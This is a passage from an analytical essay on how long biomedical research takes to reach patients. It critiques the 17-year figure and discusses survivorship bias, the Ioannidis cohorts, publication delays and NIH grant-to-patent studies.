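A longer window, or a chain of short ones, finds older research and measures its lag more accurately. It does not correct the selection of research lines, because each search still starts from something that worked. If the NSF's researchers had identified and correctly dated every ancestor of ferrites, they would know how long the successful lines had taken. They still would not know whether the crystal chemists of the 1890s had produced a hundred comparable findings or ten thousand, so they could not say what share led to anything.

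Leaving out failures weakens the NSF's main conclusion as much as it weakens any estimate of the lag. The tracings show that all five innovations had origins in non-mission research, but not that such research makes innovation more likely. The unsuccessful video recorders of the 1950s also rested on the theory of magnetism, as did many devices that never left the workshop, so tracing those failures would have found the same origins.

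## The seventeen-year figure in medicine

Writers on health policy often say that research takes an average of 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant, in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011), found that three sets of researchers had reached this number, each by measuring a different part of the path from laboratory to clinic. One of the three had been re-testing a famous 1976 study that two medical scientists carried out in reply to Project Hindsight.

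### Ten advances and 529 articles

Project Hindsight had made targeted research popular in Washington, and President Johnson said in 1966 that it was time "to zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps objected to policymakers who applied the project's finding about weapons to medicine. They published their answer, *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*, in *Science* in 1976.

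Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to list the most important advances in heart and lung medicine, and then had 40 to 50 specialists vote on the answers. The ten advances chosen, all from the previous thirty years, included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With the help of 144 consultants, they drew up 137 "essential bodies of knowledge" that had to exist before these advances could happen. Open-heart surgery, for example, needed blood typing, anticoagulants and a way to stop the heart and restart it. They then examined about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as key.

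Comroe and Dripps classed 41% of the key articles as not clinically oriented, because the authors had shown no interest in any disease when they wrote them. They classed 62% as basic research, which they defined as any work that looked for the mechanism behind an effect. A study of why a drug lowers patients' blood pressure would therefore count as basic. About two fifths of the research they called basic had a clinical aim, and Hindsight's teams would probably have called much of it directed. Comroe and Dripps described their conclusions as "diametrically opposite" to Hindsight's, but part of the difference arises because the two studies used "basic" differently.

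Their rule for choosing articles is a bigger problem. An article did not count as key if it had "not yet served directly or indirectly as a step" towards one of the ten advances. This makes survivorship bias part of the definition, so the 62% is the share of useful articles that reported basic research, and it doesn't show how much basic research proves useful.

Comroe and Dripps did not limit how far back they traced research, and some of their histories are very long. Morris and colleagues list the electrocardiogram's at 306 years from first publication to clinical advance.

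### The attempt to repeat it

In 1987 Richard Smith, then an assistant editor at the *British Medical Journal* and later its editor, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific because they had not explained how they chose the 40 physicians, how many people had declined to answer, or how they counted the votes. He still thought they had asked the right question and regretted that nobody had followed them with bigger and better studies.

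Grant, Green and Mason (2003) took up the challenge in *From Bedside to Bench*, which studied the intensive care of newborn babies. They found more gaps in Comroe and Dripps's study. Comroe and Dripps had sent some of their lists to outside reviewers, who picked an average of 8.4 key articles per list, compared with their own 6.7. They did not report how often the choices matched, whereas Isenson had measured the overlap between his two torpedo teams.

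To choose the advances, Grant and colleagues surveyed the field in three rounds. The last round went to 1,758 nurses, doctors and other staff, and 45% replied. They took the top three advances, which were mechanical ventilation, artificial surfactant (a substance that stops premature lungs from collapsing) and steroids for women about to give birth early. After talking to their sponsors, they added intravenous feeding and ultrasound. Because of an office error, the final ballot listed the steroids twice, which may have helped them reach third place.

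The attempt broke down when Grant and colleagues tried to decide which knowledge had been essential. A strict definition produced the same path for every treatment, from a basic discovery through animal trials to human trials. A loose definition set no clear limit on what counted. For example, doctors had known about the steroids for years but adopted them widely only after a researcher pooled the existing trials, so the statistical method for pooling trials was arguably essential too. Grant and colleagues also found no repeatable way to pick the key papers. They concluded that the 1976 study, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

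Grant and colleagues replaced expert judgement with citations. For each treatment they searched the *Science Citation Index* for papers published from 1995 to 1999, and called these generation 1. They collected everything those papers cited and kept the most-cited 5% as generation 2, then did the same twice more to reach generation 4. The lag was the gap between the median publication years of generations 1 and 4. It was 13 years for surfactant, 21 for intravenous feeding and 17 for each of the other three. Depending on the treatment, between 2% and 21% of the papers were in basic research journals, far below the 62% that Comroe and Dripps found. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into this, partly because over a third of the papers were in journals that nobody had classified.

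This procedure is an improvement because anyone can repeat it, but the 17-year figure depends on the decision to stop at four generations. Grant and colleagues noted that going further back would lengthen the lag. In their medians, the step from generation 3 to generation 4 added between three and five years for each treatment. If each further generation had added as much, two more would have lengthened the three 17-year lags to between 25 and 27 years. The historians who worked on TRACES had the same difficulty deciding where a tracing should begin.

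The lag is also measured to a research paper rather than to the treatment's use in patients. The dates given for the steroids show how much this matters. In 1969, Mont Liggins reported that lambs born early had well-aerated lungs if their mothers had received steroids. A human trial followed in 1972, and the treatment was in widespread use by 1999. The lag is therefore 3 years from animal finding to human trial, 17 years by citations, and 30 years from animal finding to common use.

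Grant and colleagues saw that a better study would start from early research and follow it forward. Alongside their study, colleagues at Brunel University published a pilot that did this for research done 20 years earlier.

### How Balas and Boren reached 17

The figure that entered health policy came from Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000). They wanted to show how slowly doctors adopt proven treatments. For each of nine procedures, they divided the current rate of use by the number of years since a landmark trial. The table below lists the procedures, with the year of the source they cite for current use. The last column shows how long each procedure would take to reach half of eligible patients at its own rate.

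| Procedure | Landmark trial | Later use | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack | 1971 | 20% in 1989 | 45 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% in 1997 | 28 |
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% in 1997 | 26 |
| Eye examination for diabetics | 1981 | 38.4% in 1997 | 21 |
| Stool test for bowel cancer | 1986 | 17% in 1992 | 18 |
| Foot care for diabetics | 1993 | 20% in 1998 | 13 |
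| Beta blockers after heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% in 1997 | 12 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% in 1997 | 11 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% in 1995 | 8 |

On average, use rose by 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate a procedure goes from zero to 50% in 15.6 years. Averaging the nine waiting times in the last column, instead of the nine rates, gives 20 years, because procedures whose use grew quickly dominate an average of rates. Balas and Boren's date of 1993 for the trial of diabetic foot care is also doubtful, because the article they cite for it appeared in 1989. Using 1989 raises the 15.6 years to 16.7.

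Five of the nine procedures had not reached 50% use when Balas and Boren collected the data, so their lags were right-censored. Extending each procedure's use in a straight line assumes that it will eventually reach 50%, which sets the payoff fraction at 100%. The sample was also selected for success, since every procedure had done well in a trial and been recommended.

Balas and Boren then split the 15.6 years into stages. They estimated that evidence needs at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, citing a study of how long databases take to index articles and another of treatments for heart attack. They subtracted this from 15.6, leaving 9.3 years for doctors to adopt what the reviews recommend. The steps before publication account for the remaining year or so of the 17.

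Morris and colleagues point out that the middle stage included an estimate of 6 to 13 years, and that Balas and Boren used the bottom of the range. Using the whole range, Morris and colleagues put the total at 17 to 23 years. However, the 9.3 years for adoption is what remains after subtracting the 6.3 years that evidence was estimated to take to reach textbooks. If evidence takes 13.3 years to reach them, the same subtraction leaves 2.3 years for adoption, and the total is still 17. It rises to 23 only if the 9.3 years is not recalculated.

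The total therefore depends very little on the stages. It is 15.6 years plus about 1.4, and the 15.6 follows from choosing 50% use as the end point. The same data would give a total of about 9 years with an end point of 25% use, and about 25 years with 75%. Balas and Boren asked whether 50% was an acceptable threshold for success, but their only argument for it was that guidelines often fail to change practice.

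### Adding up averages

Many published lags are sums of this kind. Morris and colleagues complain that researchers add an average for one stage, measured on one topic, to averages for other stages. If the same cases pass through every stage, the stage means add up to the mean total, but the stage medians may not add up to the median total. Suppose three treatments spend 1, 2 and 9 years in testing and then 10, 1 and 2 years waiting for adoption. The median of each stage is 2 years, so adding them gives 4. But the treatments take 11, 3 and 11 years in all, so the median total is 11.

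Dropouts cause a different error in totals made by adding the average time for each stage. Suppose half of a group of treatments take 5 years to test and the other half take 15, and sponsors abandon the slow half. The rest take another 5 years after testing to reach patients. The mean testing time for the whole group is 10 years, so adding the stages gives 15 years, but every treatment that reached patients took 10. The chances of surviving each stage also multiply, so if half of all lines of research survive each of four stages, only about 6% reach the end.

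Stages can also happen out of order. For 25 years, doctors widely used lidocaine to prevent heart-rhythm problems after heart attacks without evidence that it worked. Adding up the time to reach a guideline and the time from guideline to practice makes no sense for a treatment that is already in wide use.

The total spread anyway. *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), a National Academies report on American health care, cited Balas and Boren for a lag of about 15 to 20 years, which it called unnecessarily long. Economists have also used 17 years. A British team, two of whom also worked on the 2011 review, estimated that the health gains from cardiovascular research return 9% a year, assuming a 17-year lag. The return was 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag. The team had measured about 13 years from publication to guideline, and got to 17 by allowing for the time between funding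 and publication and for estimates in other studies. If those estimates included earlier 17-year figures, the team's agreement with them is partly circular.

### Three different questions with the same answer

Morris and colleagues searched for every study that quantified lags in health research and found 23. Few were comparable, because the researchers had chosen different start and end dates. Only one followed the lag through to implementation in practice, and there was very little on how long basic discovery takes. The third source of a 17-year figure was Katharina Wratschko's 2009 book on the drug industry, which put the time from a drug's discovery to its sale at 10 to 17 years, with a mean of 12. Her 17 is the top of a range, Grant and colleagues' is the middle of one, and Balas and Boren's is a sum.

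Morris and colleagues suggest that the averages may agree partly because long lags are hard to measure, since citation indexes go back only so far, other records are incomplete and people forget. This would limit how long the estimates could be and bring the averages closer together, as an unplanned look-back window would. Growth bias also shortens the estimates. By Balas and Boren's count, the number of articles added to Medline, the main medical database, nearly doubled in 25 years, growing about 2.7% a year. If lags were exponentially distributed and new lines of research had grown at that rate, a backward-traced mean of 17 years would correspond to a true mean of about 31.

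A limit on how far back studies search probably explains why so few report very long lags, but it does not explain the number 17 well. Balas and Boren did not trace citations, and Grant and colleagues stopped at four generations because of their own rule. Researchers who searched further back found much longer lags, including 306 years for the electrocardiogram and a median of 24 years from first description to a highly cited trial. The review has around thirty estimates, most of them under 30 years, so a few chance matches would not be surprising.

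A few of the 23 studies followed research forward, but only to publication. In one, researchers checked in 1992 on projects that an Australian hospital's ethics committee had approved between 1979 and 1981. Morris and colleagues list the time to publication as 3.9 to 5.7 years for positive results, and as 6.9 years to infinity for negative or inconclusive ones. The upper limit is infinite because so many of the negative studies were still unpublished. Tracing back from published work would miss those studies. In a similar French study, researchers had published findings from 59% of 649 approved projects after five years. The payoff fraction is therefore well below 100% even for the step from approval to publication.

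### One kind of treatment under several dates

Drugs offer the best comparison, because several teams have measured their lags and regulators record some of the dates. These are the figures that Morris and colleagues collected:

| Start date | End date | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Research that made the drug possible | On the market | 28 (range 11 to 67) |
| Discovery of the drug | On the market | 12 (range 10 to 17) |
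| Synthesis of the chemical | US approval | 11.5 |
| Start of clinical testing | US approval | 8.2 in a 1991 study, 7.5 in a 2003 study |
| Start of clinical testing | Application for US approval | 6.3 in the 1991 study, 6.0 in the 2003 study |

The longest lag is more than four times the shortest. Some of the difference arises because the studies covered different periods and drugs. But the choice of dates alone would put the lags in the same order, and starting the count at the enabling research instead of clinical testing adds about 20 years. None of these averages includes drugs that were never approved, because those drugs have no approval date.

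### Dated milestones

To address this confusion, a team that included two of the three researchers who wrote the 2011 review tried to standardize the dates. In *How long does biomedical research take*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) started from an existing scheme that divides the path from research to patients into milestones with definite dates. They collected nearly 200 possible milestones and cut them to 11, keeping those with a clear date that a researcher could find in ordinary records. The 11 include the submission of the proposal for a key study, the recruitment of the first patient, the filing of a patent, regulatory approval and the first national guideline.

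They tried the scheme on seven treatments and policies in heart disease and mental health. They arranged the work in parallel tracks, such as early human trials, large trials and national policy, and counted the time on each track only until work on the next one began. For abdominal aneurysm screening (aneurysms are dangerous bulges in the body's main artery), the equivalent of a mid-stage trial ran from 1984 to 1991, but the first large randomized trial began in 1989, so they counted five years for that stage instead of seven. Because they measured every stage on the same case and let none overlap, the stages for any single case add up to the true total.

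| Case | Lag from "discovery" to UK implementation, in years |
|---|---|
| Early intervention services for schizophrenia | 18 |
| Olanzapine, a drug for schizophrenia | 20 |
| Amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure | 23 |
| Screening for abdominal aneurysms | 26 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 48 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 49 |
| Reducing smoking | 26, 39 or 54 |

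All of these intervals exceed 17 years. Hanney and colleagues explain that earlier studies averaged the ages of all the research behind a guideline, while they followed each treatment from its beginning. They add that many earlier researchers also chose dates closer together. For the two drugs, "discovery" meant the first synthesis of the chemical for its eventual purpose, so their 20 and 23 years can be compared with the 11.5 years from synthesis to US approval. Most of the extra time comes from the later end date, national adoption in Britain.

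The lag for smoking still depends on which milestones are chosen. It is 26 years from the first evidence that smoking causes illness to the ban on television advertising, and 54 years to a broad advertising ban. The lag from the first evidence on passive smoking to the bans that followed is 39 years. Olanzapine also has a second lag, 28 years from early research to a recommendation by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. Hanney and colleagues accept that the choice of a start is somewhat arbitrary. Anyone using their milestones has to state which dates the lag runs between, and can then compare lags measured between the same milestones, but still has to decide which lag answers the question.

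End dates also depend on institutions. NICE did not exist before 1999, so no treatment could have received its recommendation earlier, however good the evidence. The health service was slow to offer cognitive behavioural therapy partly because it had too few trained therapists, and the government later paid to train more. Historical lags also depend partly on how urgently people wanted the result. American regulators let companies apply for approval of almost all AIDS drugs without completing large trials, and those drugs had the shortest development times.

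The scheme does not correct for survivorship bias. Hanney and colleagues chose seven important examples of British-funded research, in areas where they had reason to think they could make progress, and all seven had reached patients or become policy. They noted that delays which look like mistakes in hindsight may have been reasonable at the time, because nobody could know which of the candidates waiting for funding would work. Because the sample contains only successes, it cannot show how many other candidates were waiting.

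Researchers could use these milestones in a forward cohort with little change, because they can record a proposal's submission, the first patient or a patent filing on the day it happens. They could follow every drug that entered human testing in 1990 and add the later dates as they occurred. Counting the drugs that had not reached each milestone would give the fraction that had, which is missing from the studies behind the 17-year figure.

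## Medical promises followed forward and famous treatments traced back

In 2003, researchers at the University of Ioannina in Greece published a study that followed laboratory findings whose discoverers had promised a new treatment. They reported that about one in twenty had led to a licensed treatment some two decades later. In 2008 they traced famous treatments back to their origins and reported a median lag of 24 years. Because Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and John Ioannidis worked on both studies, comparing the two shows unusually well what each design can reveal.

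### A hundred and one promises

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) followed medical promises forward in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*. They searched six leading journals (*Science*, *Nature*, *Cell*, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, the *Journal of Experimental Medicine* and the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*) for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and found 101. They then checked what had become of each promise by October 2002, 19 to 24 years after publication.

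| Stage reached by October 2002 | Promises | Share of all 101 | Share of those at the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| Extensive use | 1 | 1% | 20% |

With only five licences from 101 promises, the 95% confidence interval for the payoff fraction runs from about 2% to 11%. Most of the losses came early, since 74 promises never reached a published randomized trial, the kind that assigns patients to treatments by chance. Of the 19 promises that had a good trial result, 14 still had no licence. Some of those 14 may still have been moving towards approval in 2002, in which case they are right-censored and not failures.

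The payoff fraction depends heavily on the choice of denominator. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, a paper that argues against animal research, reports that the team went through all of the roughly 25,000 articles that the six journals published in those years. It quotes a commentator named Crowley, who estimated that about 500 of them had some claim to future use in humans and put the success rate at 0.004%, or one useful class of drugs from 25,000 articles. But the team checked the fate of only 101 promises, so Crowley's figure treats the other roughly 24,900 articles as failures without anyone having looked. Some of them may well have mattered, as many articles without a clinical aim had in Comroe and Dripps's study.

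Of the 101 promises, 27 led to a randomized trial. Crowley also wrote that about 100 of the articles had resulted in a clinical trial, which makes the step from laboratory to trial look almost four times as likely to succeed as it was.

### Where the curve goes flat

Promises that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one later. A Kaplan–Meier curve of the share still waiting for a human study therefore falls for about a decade and then runs almost level. A flat stretch can be misleading if observation stops soon after it begins, but the youngest articles were about 19 years old when follow-up ended, so the team had watched every promise for roughly seven years or more after the curve flattened.

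The hazard of a first human study therefore falls with time. This may be due to sorting, in which strong promises get tested early, so those still untested after twelve years are mostly weak, although no single promise has become weaker. It may also be due to ageing, in which laboratories move on, patents run out and rival treatments arrive, so even a good idea becomes less likely to be tested. The cohort data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The difference doesn't matter for estimating the prospects of an untested twelve-year-old promise, but it matters a lot to a funder considering whether to revive one, because money might rescue an idea that had merely aged.

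The plateau is in human studies, and licences come later, so twenty years may be too short to see all the licences. But if hardly any more promises will ever enter human testing, nearly all future licences must come from those already tested in people. That puts the fraction eventually licensed between 5% and about 27%, or slightly more if some promises had human studies but no randomized trial yet. Without the data on human studies, a cure model fitted to the five licences and their dates could not have excluded a payoff fraction of 100% with very long lags.

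The cohort can't be used to estimate a typical lag from promise to licence. After about two decades, 95% of the lines of research had not led to a licence, so any median lag must be longer than the follow-up period. There probably is no median, since that would require half of the lines to reach a licence eventually.

### Companies among the authors

The strongest predictor of human testing was industry involvement in the original article. When an author worked for a company, testing happened about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) gives slightly different figures for the same cohort, 10-fold for industry authors and 3-fold for industry support.

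If the eightfold figure is a ratio of hazards, as is usual in such studies, its effect on the chance of reaching a human study depends on the baseline chance. If a promise with no company involved has a 10% chance of reaching a human study within twenty years, an eightfold hazard raises that to 57%, since 1 − 0.9^8 = 0.57. At the ends of the interval the chance would be 27% or 86%. The association is large, but how large is very uncertain.

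Companies choose which findings to work on, so a company scientist's name on a paper may be a sign that the company had already decided to develop the treatment. It doesn't show that adding such an author makes a treatment arrive sooner. Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises* (2004), leaned towards an explanation of this type. He suggested that industry mostly develops lines of research in which it took part from the start, and seldom picks up lines that others have developed independently, often with government money. If he was right, the promises without industry authors did badly partly because nobody with the means to develop them had an interest in doing so.

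Publication dates may also affect the measured times. Company scientists often have reason to hold back a paper until a patent is secure, and by then the compound may be close to its first trial. Time in this cohort is counted from the paper, so research published late will seem to have progressed quickly.

The cohort's one great success may be an example. Crowley identified it as the ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. Captopril, whose chemistry underlies virtually all the others, entered clinical trials in 1977 and won US approval in 1981, according to *Cushman, David*, the Lasker Foundation's profile of one of its inventors. The earliest articles in the cohort date from 1979, so captopril was already being tested in people when any of them appeared, and the lag from article to human testing was zero or negative. Excluding the ACE inhibitors because their development was already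 under way would leave 100 promises, none of which had reached extensive use after two decades.

Companies do not necessarily select the best science. Ioannidis's 2006 essay describes a study of 1,026 agents tested against stroke in animals. The agents that went on to human testing had reduced the area of dead brain tissue in animals by about as much as those that went no further. So, at least in stroke, something other than the animal results decided which drugs reached patients, and those that never did were not necessarily less promising.

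### Thirty-two famous treatments

The backward study is *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Alexiou, Gouvias and Ioannidis, *Science*, September 2008). David Gorski, a cancer surgeon, quotes its main results in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. The team selected the 32 interventions that had been claimed to be effective by at least one study from 1990 to 2004 with 1,000 or more citations. Ioannidis had used almost the same citation threshold in *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* (2005), which examined how often famous clinical findings hold up.

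For each intervention, the team measured the lag from the first patent or the first article on preparing, isolating or synthesizing it, whichever came earlier, to the first highly cited article claiming that it worked. The median lag was 24 years. A quarter of the lags were shorter than 14 years and a quarter were longer than 44.

The team also measured from the first description of any agent in the same wider class, because early work is often done on a chemical relative of the drug that eventually succeeds. This moved the median to 27 years and the quartiles to 21 and 50. The lower quartile rose by seven years, which suggests that many of the apparently quick treatments were late members of an older class.

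Choosing a start date can take a lot of judgement, as an example from Gorski's own field shows. He dates the idea of treating cancer by cutting off a tumour's blood supply to Judah Folkman's 1971 paper, about thirty years before a drug based on the idea reached patients. He adds that others had suspected the importance of blood supply for decades, but that Folkman's paper was the first to explicitly propose using it for treatment.

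Citations are also an imperfect guide to importance. *The Long and Winding Road* (2008), a post on a blog about the ethics of translational research, pointed out that the citation rule had missed bone marrow transplantation, the important monoclonal antibodies used in cancer, every recombinant protein and every genetic test. Its author suspected that the rule favoured common or prominent diseases because more people write papers about them. Monoclonal antibodies and recombinant proteins depend on techniques from the 1970s, so none of them could have had a lag much over thirty years by 2004. Including them would probably have lowered the upper quartile of 44 years.

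Morris and colleagues list two more intervals from the 2008 study, 0 to 28 years from first description to first human use, and 0 to 221 years from first description to first use for the specific purpose. They label both as interquartile ranges, but 221 years can hardly be an upper quartile. People must have used a treatment for its purpose before a famous article could report that it worked, and three quarters of those articles appeared within 44 years of the first description. The 221 years is presumably the longest single case.

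### Claims that later failed

By 2008 other researchers had contradicted some of the 32 claims or found weaker effects than the famous article had reported. The median lag for these interventions was 44 years. For the rest it was about 17 years (16.5 in the paper's table), which happens to match the usual figure for medicine, although the two lags are measured between quite different dates.

The authors explained that most refuted claims concerned old substances. Flavonoids, vitamin E and estrogens had been available for decades before observational studies in the 1990s linked them to implausibly large gains in survival. Observational studies compare people who happen to take a substance with those who don't, and the two groups often differ in other ways. The 44 years is therefore mostly the time a substance had been available before a claim that turned out to be wrong or exaggerated. The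 paper recommends extra caution about large benefits claimed for old interventions.

This survivorship is unusual because the team selected treatments for fame rather than proven benefit. The sample therefore includes some failures, but only ones that had first looked like successes. These failures lengthen the headline figure, so anyone who quotes 24 years as the time it takes to develop a working treatment is including lags for treatments that did not work. The figure for claims that had survived is a better estimate of that time.

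Even the 17-year figure rests on incomplete data. The team counted a claim as not refuted if others had replicated it or if nobody had yet challenged it. Others had only four years to contradict a claim published in 2004 before the study appeared, compared with eighteen for one from 1990. Refutation also has a lag, which was right-censored for the recent claims.

### What each design can estimate

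| | Promises followed forward (2003) | Famous treatments traced back (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| What put a line in the sample | An article of 1979–83 that promised a treatment or preventive | An article of 1990–2004 with at least 1,000 citations that claimed a treatment worked |
| Lines | 101 | 32 |
| Start date | The article with the promise | First preparation, isolation, synthesis or patent |
| End date | Trial, favourable trial, licence or extensive use | First highly cited claim |
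| Main result | 5% licensed after about two decades | Median lag of 24 years |
| What the design can estimate | The share of promises that reach each stage by a given age | How old treatments are when they become famous |
| What it leaves unknown | The typical lag of successes, because there were only five | The share of candidates that succeed |

The 2008 results don't show the odds of success, since the median would be 24 years whether laboratories had isolated 40 substances or 40,000 to get those 32 treatments. The article's opening paragraph instead takes the odds from the earlier cohort, with its five licences out of 101. Gorski likewise takes the duration from one study and the odds from the other in concluding that translation takes close to two decades and that less than 5% of promising claims ever become therapies. The evidence doesn't support the word "ever", because the team stopped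 counting when the cohort was only about two decades old.

One questionable way to combine the studies is to use the backward lags to estimate how many licences were still to come. The promises were on average about 21 years old in October 2002. On the main lags from 2008, roughly 42% of famous treatments had arrived by that age, so the five licences would be 42% of an eventual total of about 12, a payoff fraction of 12%. On the wider-class lags, only 25% had arrived, and the payoff fraction becomes 20%.

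Both answers are consistent with the ceiling of about 27%, but neither deserves much trust. The 2008 study usually started counting earlier, at first synthesis instead of at a published promise, and stopped at a famous article instead of a licence. Growth bias would also have shortened the lags measured by tracing treatments back, by an unknown amount.

Hooker (2008), in *Re: New ways of measuring research*, a message to a mailing list, suggested extending the backward study to trials without a positive outcome, or to a representative sample of all reported trials, for a better picture of the return on investment. This would help a little, by including failures from the trial stage onwards. But 74 of the 101 promises in the forward cohort never reached a published randomized trial, and a sample of trials would still miss all of them.

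### How the cohort chose its promises

The 5% figure from the 2003 study applies only to the kind of research the study selected. *Nature* and *Cell* reject most submissions, so one might expect the articles they publish to do better than the average laboratory finding. But striking claims are also more likely to get into such journals, and striking early results tend to shrink when others repeat them. Ioannidis raised this possibility in 2004, when he suggested that the basic science of the time had often been immature in its claims. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the study can't show which is larger because it has no comparison group of articles from lesser journals.

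The requirement of an explicit promise matters just as much. Scientists who mention a treatment are probably closer to having one than those who don't, so the requirement favors research that is already further along. It also excludes every finding whose use nobody foresaw, so a funder could not use the 5% to decide how much to spend on curiosity-driven biology.

Hindsight may also have influenced which articles the team selected. The team read them some twenty years after publication, when the successful drugs were well known. Deciding whether an article "clearly stated" a promise takes judgement, and a reader who knows that a drug worked may be more likely to see a promise in a sentence about blood pressure. A list drawn up in 1983 would have avoided this problem. Any such bias would raise the payoff fraction, however, which makes a result as low as 5% more convincing.

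The cohort's long follow-up is its great strength, but a study that follows promises for twenty years can only show how research worked at least twenty years ago. These promises date from before most of modern genetics. Ioannidis argued in 2004 that molecular medicine and better standards for clinical evidence offered a better environment for turning research into treatments. He may have been right, but testing this with twenty years of follow-up on promises from 2004 would have taken until the mid-2020s.

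### Studies that never reach print

A promise counted as tested only if its trial had been published. The cohort therefore also depends on the time from starting a study to publishing it, which is longer for negative studies than for positive ones. Much of the best evidence on this delay comes from another forward cohort, in Stern and Simes, *Publication bias* (1997).

The researchers began with 748 studies that the ethics committee of the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital in Sydney had approved between September 1979 and December 1988. In July 1992 they sent each lead investigator a questionnaire, and got answers for 520 of the studies. Investigators of older projects replied less often, so the answers underrepresented earlier studies even though the original list was complete.

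Of the 520 studies, 100 never began, 45 of them for lack of money. Investigators abandoned another 70, mainly because they could not recruit enough patients. Six of those 70, all clinical trials, stopped because early results were negative. Only 321 studies had results to analyse, and 218 of them used a statistical test for their main question. Stern and Simes measured time to publication for studies with results, so studies that never began or were abandoned before then are missing from their publication times. If they had counted all the approved studies, the share published would have been much lower.

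Among the 218 studies, those with a statistically significant result were 2.3 times as likely to be published at any given time as those with a null result (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.7). After five years, 52% of the significant studies had been published, compared with 27% of the null ones. The median time from approval to publication was 4.8 years for significant results and 8.0 years for null ones.

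The analysis properly treated the unpublished studies as censored cases. Of the 52 null studies, 23 (44%) had been published or were in press by the time of the questionnaire. The estimated curve reaches 50% at eight years, and the crude percentage is lower because it makes no allowance for studies that started late.

The confidence interval for the null studies' median runs from 6.9 years to infinity, so the data cannot exclude the possibility that half of all null studies are never published. Morris and colleagues, who date the approvals to 1979–81, list these two figures as the ends of a range. The figures are not quartiles, as a reader might assume, because more than a quarter of the null studies were in print after five years.

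In the same paper, only about 64% of studies with fewer than 100 participants had been published when the record ended. The upper quartile, the time by which three quarters would be published, is therefore unknown, and that many may never be published.

Most of the difference arose before submission. Investigators submitted 78% of their significant studies but only 54% of their null ones. Submitted studies had similar success rates, 87% for significant results and 82% for null ones. Stern and Simes acknowledge that some investigators may have held back null results because earlier rejections had led them to expect more.

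Later work found the same pattern but different durations. *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication* followed 785 trials from completion. The median wait was 2.1 years for positive trials and 3.2 for negative ones, and positive trials were about twice as likely to be published at any given time. These waits are shorter than in Sydney partly because they were measured from completion instead of ethics approval, but the ratio between positive and negative results is much the same. *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees*, a review, found that about 20% of studies had been published three years after ethics approval, compared with about 50% three years after trial registration. Those figures come from different cohorts, so the starting date may not explain the whole gap.

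Because of these delays, 27 is a minimum for the number of promises tested in a randomized trial, and the 70% success rate among them is probably too high. In Sydney, 68% of studies with significant results had been published or were in press, against 44% of those with null results. If trials of the 101 promises had gone unpublished at the same rates, about 46 promises would have been tested, about 61% of them with a favourable trial. This correction is surely too large, because a promise counts as tested once any one of its trials is published, and most promises had more time for that than the Sydney studies did. But some of the 74 promises that seem never to have reached a trial may have failed in one that was never published.

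Stern and Simes advised reviewers who pool the results of many trials to include only those that began before a set date, early enough for slow results to have been published. A reviewer who includes every published trial, whatever its starting date, will collect the quick positive results of recent trials but miss the negative results not yet published.

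## Grants, patents and citations: large records that stop at the present

The medical cohort of 101 promises included its failures, but it produced only five licences, too few to estimate a typical lag. Researchers can now match databases of grants, articles and patents by computer and follow hundreds of thousands of research lines. The choice of cases no longer depends on a historian's judgement of which are important, and a few of these studies also count the lines that led nowhere. But every database ends at its last update and holds only what people recorded in a standard form.

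### From 365,380 grants to patents

Li, Azoulay and Sampat, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (*Science*, 2017), followed almost every grant that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded from 1980 to 2007. They searched US patents issued up to 2012 for two kinds of link to these grants. A direct link is a patent that acknowledges the grant, as US law requires when federal money helped pay for the invention. An indirect link is a company's patent that cites an article from research the grant funded.

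| End point | Share of the 365,380 grants |
|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges the grant | 8.4% (30,829 grants) |
| A private-sector patent cites an article from the grant | 31% (112,408 grants) |
| The patent on a marketed drug acknowledges the grant | Under 1% |
| The patent on a marketed drug cites an article from the grant | 5% |

The payoff fraction therefore varies more than thirtyfold with the end point, for the same grants over the same years. A patent citation is a much weaker sign of payoff than a patent that the grant itself produced. Applicants must disclose earlier work that bears on their invention, and because the penalties for omissions are severe, they may cite articles that had no influence on them. Other features of the method make the 31% too low, because Li and colleagues counted only articles that were published within five years of the funding and cited directly by a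 patent. The 5% in the last row is not comparable with the matching rate of five licences among the 101 promises, because an article cited in a drug's patent need not have led to the drug.

The 31% also mixes grants of very different ages. By 2012, a grant from 1980 had had 32 years to be linked to a patent, and a grant from 2007 had had five. Li and colleagues therefore plotted the share of grants linked to a patent at each age, using only the grants that had reached that age. Some of their curves fall at later ages, even though a grant cited by a patent stays cited, because the later points leave out the more recent grants. Only grants from 1987 or earlier could be 25 years old by 2012, and a smaller share of these must have been linked to a patent than of later grants at younger ages. Companies may have cited less science in the 1980s, or the early records may be less complete.

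They also fitted hazard models to separate the effect of a grant's age from that of its award year. Each grant contributes one observation for every year until its first patent link or the end of the record, about 3.4 million grant-years in total, and the models include a separate effect for each award year. This correctly treats unlinked grants as right-censored.

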